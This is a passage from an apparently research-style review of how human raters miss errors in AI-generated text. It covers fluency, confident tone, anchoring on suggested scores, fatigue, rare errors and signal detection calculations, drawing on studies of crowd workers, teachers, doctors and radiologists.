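If raters rely on partial matches, they should miss plausible substitutions more often than implausible ones. The missed errors that reviewers have published fit this prediction, including John Doe and the 100 passengers that should have been 95. But this is weak evidence, because language models seldom make implausible substitutions, so the errors that annotators *caught* may have been just as plausible. Irons and colleagues planted only plausible errors, so their study can't compare the two kinds either. The hidden bugs in McAleese and colleagues' study were hard to find, which is consistent with the prediction, but they were in computer code and the comparison with natural bugs was biased.

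The RAGTruth audit could provide a better test without a new experiment, because it contains both the errors the first annotators marked and those they missed. Researchers could measure how closely each wrong phrase resembles the correct one, then check whether the resemblance is closer for the missed errors.

Raters who read a long text in order and run out of time or patience are likely to miss more errors near the end. Fatigue over a session could add to this. Laboratory studies provide no direct evidence for this pattern because they have mostly used single sentences. In one Dutch experiment, people accepted wrong words closely related to the correct ones about equally often near the start of a statement (25.3%) and near the end (24.2%). But people read a sentence in seconds, so this result is almost no evidence about how they check a 770-word caption. Researchers could easily test this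 on model output by planting the same error in the first sentence for some raters and in the last for others.

Grammar may matter more than position within a sentence. In 1987, Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs, much as the RAGTruth annotators did, but relying on what they already knew. The readers caught 80% of the falsehoods in main clauses and 69% of those in subordinate clauses. When "and" joined two clauses, it made no difference which one was false. A rater might therefore be more likely to catch the same false claim about rust in "Engineers found rust in all four cables" than in "The footbridge, which engineers closed after finding rust in all four cables, reopened in 2021". Models write many sentences of the second type, but it is still a guess that raters of their output show the same gap.

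Satisfaction of search predicts that a rater who has found one error will miss more of the others. These misses would matter a great deal when raters mark every faulty span or correct a draft that somebody will use, but not when they only give a pass-or-fail verdict.

The RAGTruth labels can't be used to tell whether finding one error makes a rater more likely to miss others. The original annotators must often have marked one error in a response and missed others, but this would also happen if they missed errors at random. Flawed responses had about three faulty spans each, and a rater who overlooks two errors in three at random will typically find one and miss two. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to show raters the same planted error in two versions of an answer, one with an obvious mistake earlier on and one without, and compare how often they catch it.

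## How far do fluent wording and a ready-made verdict sway the rater?

Presentation can sway a rater's verdict only when the rater hasn't fully checked every detail against the source, and most raters leave some details unchecked or half checked. Suppose a model writes that engineers found rust in all four cables of the Harrow Lock footbridge, when the source mentions only two. A rater may accept the sentence because it reads easily and so feels true. If the model writes that engineers "clearly established" the rust, the rater may accept the claim because the model sounds knowledgeable. If the screen already shows the label "supported", the rater may start from that label and adjust their judgment too little.

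People often run these influences together, but an experiment can separate them by changing one and keeping the rest the same.

| Influence | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | Legibility or simplicity of the text | The facts, the stated confidence, and no verdict on show |
| Confident tone | "May" or "clearly" | The facts and the difficulty of the text |
| Ready-made verdict or draft | Whether raters see one, and whether it is too harsh or too lenient | The claim and its source |

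Fluent wording and a confident tone should only make raters more likely to accept a claim. A ready-made verdict can sway them either way, because labelling a correct claim "unsupported" could lead them to wrongly reject it. This pull towards whatever the rater saw first is called anchoring. It can happen because people adjust too little from a starting point, or because they treat the verdict as evidence from someone competent. Attributing the verdict to different sources helps to distinguish these explanations, since a mere starting point should have the same effect whoever supplied it.

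### Does easy reading make a claim feel true?

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy it feels to take in information. According to an explanation in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, people learn over time that ease tends to go with truth, so they come to treat it as a sign of truth. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, which would explain why people rate repeated statements as truer.

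In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read, without repeating any of them. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the easily read statements true more often. *Processing of veracity cues* describes the students as accepting the legible statements at a rate above chance, whether or not they were true, and the less legible ones at about chance. Legibility therefore made the students more inclined to answer "true" without changing how well they told true statements from false ones.

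The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. The effect of repetition was about 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues.

The effect may be even smaller for raters. The students had to rely on memory, and half the statements were about obscure cities, whereas a rater can look at the source. Language models also write nearly everything in the same smooth prose. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that a change in ease can matter more than its level. If so, a smooth sentence that follows many others should gain little from being smooth, and a clumsy but correct sentence might be affected most.

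Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018), in *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, found that how easily people processed a statement still influenced whether they judged it true, even when they had explicit advice about it. Advice is weaker evidence than a passage that settles the question, so the finding doesn't show whether fluency would still sway a rater who has found the right sentence in the source.

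### How much does a confident tone hide?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions from specifications and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Others asked for simple words, as if to a child, or for long words and technical terms. Crowd workers recruited through Prolific then marked whether each output contained various kinds of error. For each kind of error, the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true rate.

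The study's most relevant error type here is inconsistency, where the output changes or misrepresents information in the request. For the summaries and product descriptions, raters could see the evidence on the screen.

| Instruction to the model | Inconsistent according to crowd workers | Inconsistent according to the researchers | Crowd rate as a share of the researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
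| No special instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 58% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 13% |
| Simple language | 4.1% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Complex language | 2.4% | 10.2% | 24% |

Crowd workers reported inconsistency less than a third as often in assertive outputs as in cautious ones, although the researchers found slightly more of it in the assertive outputs. The pattern was the same for factual errors, which the crowd workers could look for using Wikipedia or Google. They reported factual errors in 7.1% of cautious outputs and 2.2% of assertive ones, while the researchers found them in 12.5% and 24.6%.

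The last column isn't a hit rate, because some of the errors that crowd workers reported may have been false alarms, and cautious wording could have drawn more of those. The researchers' figures also rest on small samples. They had 300 outputs across five kinds of instruction, or about 60 each, so 19.3% is only about 11 outputs, and the difference between 14.6% and 19.3% could easily be chance. The drop in errors reported by the crowd is better supported, because it comes from about 300 outputs for each kind of instruction, before excluding refusals, which made up 24% of the cautious models' outputs.

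The rows for simple and complex language are a rough test of whether easy reading hides errors. Crowd workers caught almost the same share of errors in both, which suggests that it doesn't. The evidence is weak, because they also rated the simple outputs as less assertive, and that difference in tone could have offset any effect of easier reading.

A larger problem with the comparison of tones is that Hosking and colleagues had the models write each version afresh, rather than inserting the same errors into cautious and assertive versions of a text. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to contain fewer factual statements, so the errors in the assertive outputs may simply have been harder to find.

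Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, avoided this by changing only the words that express confidence. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model reason step by step to a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of this reasoning clean and planted a single kind of error in the rest. They then made the wording of the reasoning hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Each of 800 crowd workers saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

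People said yes for 50.4% of the hedged examples, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone had a statistically significant effect on these answers but almost no effect on how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

The 10-point drop doesn't necessarily mean 10 points more misses. People reported an error in 39.4% of the examples with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. These average 58%, which is higher than the figure for any of the three tones, so the tone figures must include the clean examples, where people wrongly reported an error 15.5% of the time. A confident tone may have lowered people's sensitivity to errors or raised their criterion for reporting one. A higher criterion would also have reduced their false alarms. Park and colleagues report that the effect was most pronounced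 for missing steps, which were also the errors people found hardest to detect.

The result is more convincing because hedging should have had the opposite effect if people had judged by meaning alone. A hedge weakens a claim, so when the picture has no dog, "there might be a dog" is less wrong than "there is definitely a dog." Yet people reported more errors in the hedged versions.

Both studies found that raters reported fewer errors in assertive outputs than in cautious ones, but the drop was about two-thirds in the 2023 study and about a fifth in the later one. The later figure is the better guide to the effect of tone alone, because that study kept the actual errors the same. The earlier study may have picked up something broader, since its crowd workers also marked answers as less factual when the researchers had paired them with the wrong question, even though the instructions told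 them to judge factuality separately. People seem to form a general impression of an answer and let it affect how they judge particular errors, and an assertive answer seems to make a good impression. Outputs that crowd workers considered more assertive also got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68.

### When the answer already has a score

In an experiment reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 teachers across Greece one student's work in the teacher's own subject, with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. A list beside it marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair score by counting the correct ones.

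The suggested score was always 5, and it was always wrong. For some teachers, the list showed four correct answers, so the fair score was 8 and 5 was too harsh. For the others, it showed one correct answer, so the fair score was 2 and 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether they told teachers that the 5 came from a human colleague or from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

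| Suggested score | Average distance from the fair score, human label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh by 3 points | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient by 3 points | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the score was too harsh, the AI label left teachers further from the fair score. The simple averages differ by 0.2 points, or 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, Goulas and colleagues report a difference of 0.3 points, or 22%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, though the range of uncertainty includes an effect of 0.3 points in either direction. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the harsh and lenient cases.

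The label mattered much less than the error that remained under both labels. Teachers began with a score that was 3 points off and finished, on average, between 1.4 and 1.9 points off, so roughly half or more of the error remained. This looks like strong anchoring, but the experiment can't confirm it because no group graded the work without a suggested score. Some teachers might have given a student with one correct answer more than 2 out of 10 anyway, out of kindness or to credit effort, which could explain why they corrected the lenient errors less. Others may have thought that counting answers is a poor way to grade. The participants were also filling in a short survey with little at stake, for which the researchers gave half a euro to charity.

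A score that is too harsh resembles a false alarm, because it finds fault with good work, and a score that is too lenient resembles a miss. Teachers were more likely to let a false alarm stand when the grader was called an AI, but the label had no clear effect on misses. If the same is true of grounded claims, a wrong verdict of "unsupported" would sway raters more if it came from an AI than from a colleague, but a wrong verdict of "supported" would not. The experiment didn't test this directly, and a grade is a matter of degree, unlike a count of rusty cables.

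Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence, but their statistical support for this is hard to interpret. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own scores, so the scores may have influenced the ratings. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers considered the AI less able than the human grader in both cases, but they explain the harsh result by saying that the AI label went with *higher* perceived ability.

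*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions had a much larger effect on radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on the standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

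| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures compare cases with right suggestions to cases with wrong ones, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The gap doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Still, even the very experienced radiologists, with the image in front of them, got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

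Timing may be part of the explanation. The radiologists saw a suggestion while making up their minds. The PhD students in Huang and colleagues' experiment judged each claim before they saw the AI checker's verdict, and they usually kept a right answer when the checker was wrong. This only hints that committing to a judgement first reduces the influence of someone else's, because the two tasks differ in so many other ways.

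### Editing a draft

A draft provides more to start from than a score does. It already contains the wording, the conclusion and the choice of topics, and an editor may improve the prose without reconsidering any of those choices.

In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained significant errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists these as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug.

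In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four errors in AI-generated drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would be wrong about those doctors. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that few edits may mean either that the model was accurate or that nobody looked closely.

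Neither summary of the simulation specifies which patient records the doctors could consult, so it is unclear how far the study bears on checking claims against visible evidence. A doctor who knows the signs could suspect a blood clot or a diabetic emergency from the patient's message alone. To correct outdated vaccine advice, a doctor has to know the current guidance or look it up. The two-thirds figure therefore combines failures to compare the draft with the message and failures of knowledge, and four errors are too few to make separating them worthwhile.

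The study also did not include doctors who wrote their own replies, some of whom might have missed the blood clot too. The misspelt drug name is the only error that clearly came from the draft, because a doctor writing without the draft would have had to make the same misspelling independently.

Evidence on people who edit automatic image descriptions is thinner, since Wei and colleagues didn't count the errors left in the captions their annotators corrected. Radiology offers a partial contrast, from a study where the task was to find errors rather than finish a document. For *RadMatch* (2026), four board-certified radiologists marked errors in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 2.7 errors per reading in reports with three or four planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. If each mark matched a different planted error, they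 caught between 60% and 90% of them. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with none planted, so suspicion alone doesn't explain their marks.

These radiologists did far better than the doctors did with their drafts, but the instructions may not be the reason, because the studies also used different specialists and different errors. *RadMatch* had several errors per report, while the doctors saw one faulty draft among several sound ones. To find out how editing affects error detection, researchers would have to give the same faulty description to two groups, ask one to mark errors and the other to make it ready for use, and compare which errors each group misses.

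### When raters resist

Outside the laboratory, many professionals make little use of AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined about ten months of records from 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Changing the model's instructions raised the figure from 12% to 20%. Adoption was also low in the working-clinic trials reviewed in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts they did use.

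This makes it unlikely that doctors approve whatever a model gives them, but it is weaker evidence about how often they miss errors. A doctor who discards four drafts out of five, perhaps because they are too long, may still read the fifth carelessly. People are also likely to keep the drafts that look right, and those can contain plausible errors.

*For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often substitutes a word that sounds right but makes no sense, which a reader can notice without checking anything. But a language model's errors usually make sense. *For the record* also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot in AI-written notes, and Park and colleagues found something similar with missing steps in reasoning.

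Distrust seems to make people check more, but the evidence is mostly correlational. In the survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians estimated that they verified about 70% of what AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, and those who had seen the tools make mistakes verified more. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), as Park and colleagues summarise it, found that people's attitudes to AI were a better predictor of whether they caught its errors than their demographics were.

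The Greek teachers do not fit this view well. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for whether it would be ethical, yet they corrected the harsh score less when they thought an AI had given it. Their general dislike of AI grading evidently did not make them check a particular AI grade more carefully.

Resisting an AI's suggestions doesn't always make people more accurate. *Generating Real‐World Evidence* cites a study of AI systems that extract measures of hospital quality from medical records. In nearly half of the disagreements, the human reviewer was wrong. Experiments that show people only wrong suggestions can't detect when people reject correct ones. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, any teacher who ignored the suggested 5 and counted the correct answers would have scored perfectly, but the same habit would waste good advice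 from an accurate grader. The researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, to test whether background information and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

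## Do fatigue and the rarity of errors make checking worse?

A rater who has accepted 299 correct claims in a row may also accept the wrong claim that comes next. They may be tired, in which case a break should help. But they may also have learned that the model is nearly always right, and so want more evidence before rejecting a claim. That can happen even to a rested rater, and rest won't change it. Long sessions and rare errors often occur together, so counting the misses at the end of a shift doesn't show which of the two caused them.

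### What happens during a long watch

In the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines during long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and in 1948 he published results from his clock test, in which people watched a hand move round a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

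*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, reports that in Mackworth's experiments a half-hour break, feedback on performance or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Psychologists have offered several explanations:

- **Depleted resources.** Sustained attention draws on a limited supply of mental effort, which runs down.
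- **Boredom.** Almost nothing happens, so people respond mindlessly or start thinking about something else.
- **A shift in criterion.** People expect too many signals at first, discover how rare they are, and become less willing to report one.

The last explanation doesn't involve tiredness. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported it, finding that people tended to start by reporting more signals than there were and then move towards the true number.

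Researchers have tried to distinguish a shift in criterion from a loss of sensitivity by checking whether false alarms fall along with hits, as they should if only the criterion shifts. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s mostly found a shift in criterion, but a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell in most of the 138 conditions they examined.

Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that some of this apparent loss of sensitivity was really a shift to a stricter criterion. When people already raise almost no false alarms, that rate can't fall any further, so a stricter criterion shows up only as fewer hits, which looks like lost sensitivity. Their participants picked out names of four-legged animals from a series of words, and for one group the words included other animals as lures to provoke false alarms. When they compared responses to the targets and the lures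 alone, the criterion had shifted but sensitivity hadn't fallen. Critics objected to the study's methods, and the review points out that the study ignored much of the earlier literature. Studies of raters checking a good model will have the same problem, because those raters rarely reject anything.

There is also reason to doubt that a rater's attention declines as a radar operator's does, because a document stays on the screen while a blip vanishes within seconds. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over time when signals stay in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where experts keep each image in view until they choose to move on.

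The analysis by See and colleagues also predicted almost no loss of sensitivity when people compared letters, digits or similar symbols that were all in view, at around five items a minute. Raters who spend ten seconds or more on each claim work at roughly that pace. The prediction applies less well when raters have to scroll between the claim and a long source, because they must then hold one of them in memory.

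### Do annotators get worse as they go on?

There is little direct evidence. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates tired annotators, but the sources it reviewed gave no figures for how much fatigue lowers performance. It therefore assumes values, such as a 2% drop each time an annotator passes a threshold of work done.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, mostly in seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Tweet length made almost no difference. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came before agreement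 fell sharply.

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the students had begun labeling partly automatically, because the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later batches. This is weak evidence of fatigue. If the labels in the finished dataset were in random order, the average run would be about 1.6, so a slight change in the mix of labels could produce most of the increase.

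Timing predicted agreement much better. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with deadlines and the end of the semester, when the students spread their work over more days. Their standards may have drifted apart between sessions. Students who worked side by side may also have talked, which could explain why the 0.98 is surprisingly high, although the researchers describe the labels as independent. Because sentiment is partly a matter of opinion, the study measures consistency rather than missed errors.

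Other studies measured accuracy, with conflicting results. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), crowd workers judged whether social network profiles were genuine. Their accuracy tended to fall as they went on, even though the profiles were in random order and so the later ones were no harder on average. The analysis covers only the first ten profiles, so the decline suggests boredom or haste more than exhaustion. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges read pairs of documents and chose the more human one. Their accuracy showed no clear change between the early, middle and late parts of a session, but their choices were close to an even split overall, so fatigue could not have reduced accuracy much.

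*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowd workers for much longer and found an average drop in accuracy of only 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Tired workers may have dropped out, because they could stop whenever they liked, which employees with a daily quota are less free to do.

People often work faster as they go on, but it is hard to tell why. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowd workers checking public statements spent much less time on the last statements than on the first, and tended to make fewer searches. They could have been tired or bored, or they could have learned to find the evidence more efficiently.

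### Rare targets are easier to miss

The evidence on rarity is much stronger, though most of it comes from searching pictures. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that also found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

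*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in a meta-analysis. Each comparison set a condition with targets in 1–30% of images against one with targets in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one. This criterion was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects, was about the same, with a difference of only 0.13 that was not significantly different from zero.

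The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

The shift was considerably larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback usually confirms that they were right to report nothing, so they learn not to expect a target. Raters who check a model's claims seldom get feedback after each one, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

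Without feedback, the shift can reverse. In some classification experiments, people widened their definition of a category as examples of it became rarer. Similarly, a rater who hasn't seen a clear error for an hour might begin to reject loose paraphrases they would have accepted earlier. Caruso and colleagues report that this reversal doesn't reliably occur in visual search, where withholding feedback mostly shrinks or removes the usual shift.

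How often people expect to find something seems to matter more than how often it actually appears. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment in which 290 people on a medical labelling platform looked for cancerous cells. Of the images they had to label, 20% showed such a cell. The researchers mixed in other images on which people got feedback, and set the share showing cancerous cells to either 20% or 50%. When 20% of the feedback images showed them, people who gave yes-or-no answers missed between 35% and 40% of the cancerous cells. At 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the images they had to label were the same.

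Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells without getting any feedback, so being told that targets are rare can be enough to produce a high miss rate. Taking the majority verdict of seven students slightly raised the miss rate. If three people each miss 40% of targets independently, their majority misses about 35%, but once individuals miss more than half, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A team that asks several raters to check each claim therefore can't assume that a majority vote will reduce misses.

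Mind wandering may connect rarity with boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. As the title indicates, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This may be consistent with the meta-analysis, because someone whose mind is wandering and who keeps pressing "no target" will have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which can look much like a stricter criterion for reporting a target.

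Rare targets are easier to miss in text as well as in pictures. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people 300 emails in a simulated clerical job and made 1%, 5% or 20% of them phishing attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Each person at that rate received only three attacks, too few to judge any individual's performance. Spotting a suspicious email is also a different task from comparing a claim with its source.

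### How strict should a rater be?

Missing more errors when errors are rare can be perfectly rational. Suppose that a rater wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Let *p* be the prevalence of wrong claims, and let *x* be the apparent evidence that a particular claim is wrong, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves of signal detection theory. Before the rater looks, the odds that the claim is wrong are p/(1 − p). The evidence multiplies those odds by e^(d′x), so afterwards they are:

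odds that the claim is wrong = [p/(1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

The rater should reject the claim when these odds exceed 1. Setting them equal to 1 and solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The two error rates follow from it, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z:

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

The table applies these formulas to a rater with a d′ of 2 who checks 1,000 claims.

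| Prevalence | Best criterion | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong claims | Wrong claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 500 | 79 |
| 30% | 0.42 | 28% | 8% | 300 | 85 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 2% | 100 | 54 |
| 5% | 1.47 | 68% | 0.7% | 50 | 34 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 10 | 9 |

The rater's ability is the same in every row. When 5% of claims are wrong, a claim that looks moderately suspicious is still probably correct, because 19 claims in 20 are. A rater who rejected every such claim would reject more correct claims than wrong ones.

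The result depends heavily on treating misses and false alarms as equally harmful. If a miss does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes ln[(1 − p)/(pk)] / d′. With a prevalence of 5% and misses 19 times as harmful, the criterion returns to zero and the miss rate to 16%. A hospital might well want its raters to use that criterion, but raters whose pay depends on their overall accuracy have a reason to let most errors through.

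People in experiments seem to shift their criterion less than they would if they followed the formula. Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 7% of targets at a prevalence of 50%. If their criterion was neutral at that point, their d′ was about 2.95, and with the best criterion they would have missed about 53% of targets at a prevalence of 1%, but they missed 30%. The imaginary rater in this report's first worked example, who missed 40% of errors at a prevalence of 5%, also flagged claims more readily than the best criterion would require. With that criterion, the rater would have missed about 72% of the errors but made 42 mistakes in total per 1,000 claims instead of 65.

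### Can a better model make human checking worse?

If a developer cuts a model's rate of wrong claims from 30% to 5%, a rater who adjusts fully to the lower rate will catch 32% of the errors instead of 72%. Sawyer and Hancock describe a similar "prevalence paradox" in computer security, where automatic filters stop most attacks and the human operator becomes more likely to miss those that get through.

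In the table, the number of wrong claims that get past the rater falls from 85 to 34, so the better model doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. But the number of errors the rater catches also falls, from 215 to 16. An organisation that relies on human review as an independent safeguard would therefore have a much weaker one, even though its documents contained fewer errors. A better model also doesn't always reduce the number of errors that get through. When the prevalence of errors falls from 50% to 30%, that number rises slightly, from 79 to 85.

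Better models may also make subtler errors, as Saito and colleagues found when they tested automatic detectors on image captions. That would lower the rater's sensitivity (d′) as well as raise their criterion. If errors had a prevalence of 5% and d′ fell from 2 to 1.5, the miss rate at the best criterion would rise from 68% to 89%.

Many experiments use far more errors than a good model makes, so their miss rates may be too low to apply to everyday use. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* acknowledges this about its own phishing test, in which half the emails were attacks. It explains that a realistic share would have required people to judge many more emails.

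The experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which about 30% of the answers were wrong, gives a sense of how large the difference could be. Treating the participants who had the full article as a single rater, the published averages imply a false-alarm rate of about 9%, a d′ of almost exactly 2, and a criterion of about 0.35, close to the best value for that prevalence. These participants missed about a quarter of the errors. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, they would have missed the same share without adjusting their criterion, a little under half if they had adjusted it halfway to the best value for the new prevalence, and about 70% if they had adjusted it fully.

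Which of these is most realistic depends on whether raters learn how rare errors are. They may get little feedback, but they can read that a model is highly accurate, or notice that they haven't found any errors all week.

### Does practice make up for it?

Raters also gain experience during a long project, which can offset some of the harm. In early vigilance research, one group found that practice from one day to the next improved sensitivity, increasing correct detections and reducing false ones. Fisk and Schneider found that people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline during a session. Checking varied claims against new documents is unlikely to become automatic, though finding dates or names in a familiar kind of form might.

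Evidence from annotation is more ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues found that crowd workers who completed more items tended to be more accurate, but the better workers may have stayed longer. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), annotators looked for barriers in images, and their accuracy tended to rise as they labelled more. Most of the gain came on images with no barrier, so they mainly learned to raise fewer false alarms. The gain is little evidence that they missed fewer barriers.

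## Does help from an AI checker make people more accurate?

Suppose a rater has to judge the claim that engineers found rust in all four cables of the Harrow Lock footbridge, and an AI checker has already read the passage. The checker could display the sentence about "two of its four cables" for the rater to compare with the claim. It could also write an explanation, give a verdict such as "unsupported", add a confidence score, or argue both sides. Only the displayed sentence gives the rater something to check the claim against. An explanation may paraphrase the source, but the rater has to trust the paraphrase, and a verdict or score alone includes no evidence.

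Average accuracy is a poor test of whether an AI checker helps people. If the checker is usually right, people become more accurate just by copying it, but they also copy its mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often whether or not its answer was correct.

### Passages or an explanation?

The 162 participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues each checked 15 answers, five from each of three articles about threatened animals. The answers covered where a study took place, what technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the researchers found and what they recommended. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One planted answer gave the location as Alberta, Canada, instead of Scotland.

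The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of 54. The first group had the full article as a searchable PDF. The second saw only the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, as ranked by a standard search method. The third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

The rough miss rates given earlier for this experiment follow from each group's accuracy and acceptance. With 30% of answers wrong:

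accuracy = 0.7 × (1 − false-alarm rate) + 0.3 × (1 − miss rate)

acceptance = 0.7 × (1 − false-alarm rate) + 0.3 × miss rate

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives:

miss rate = 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy) / 0.6

For the explanation group, this is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 60%. The last four rows of the table are estimates calculated this way from the group averages, rather than figures from the paper.

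| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Estimated miss rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Estimated sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Estimated criterion (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

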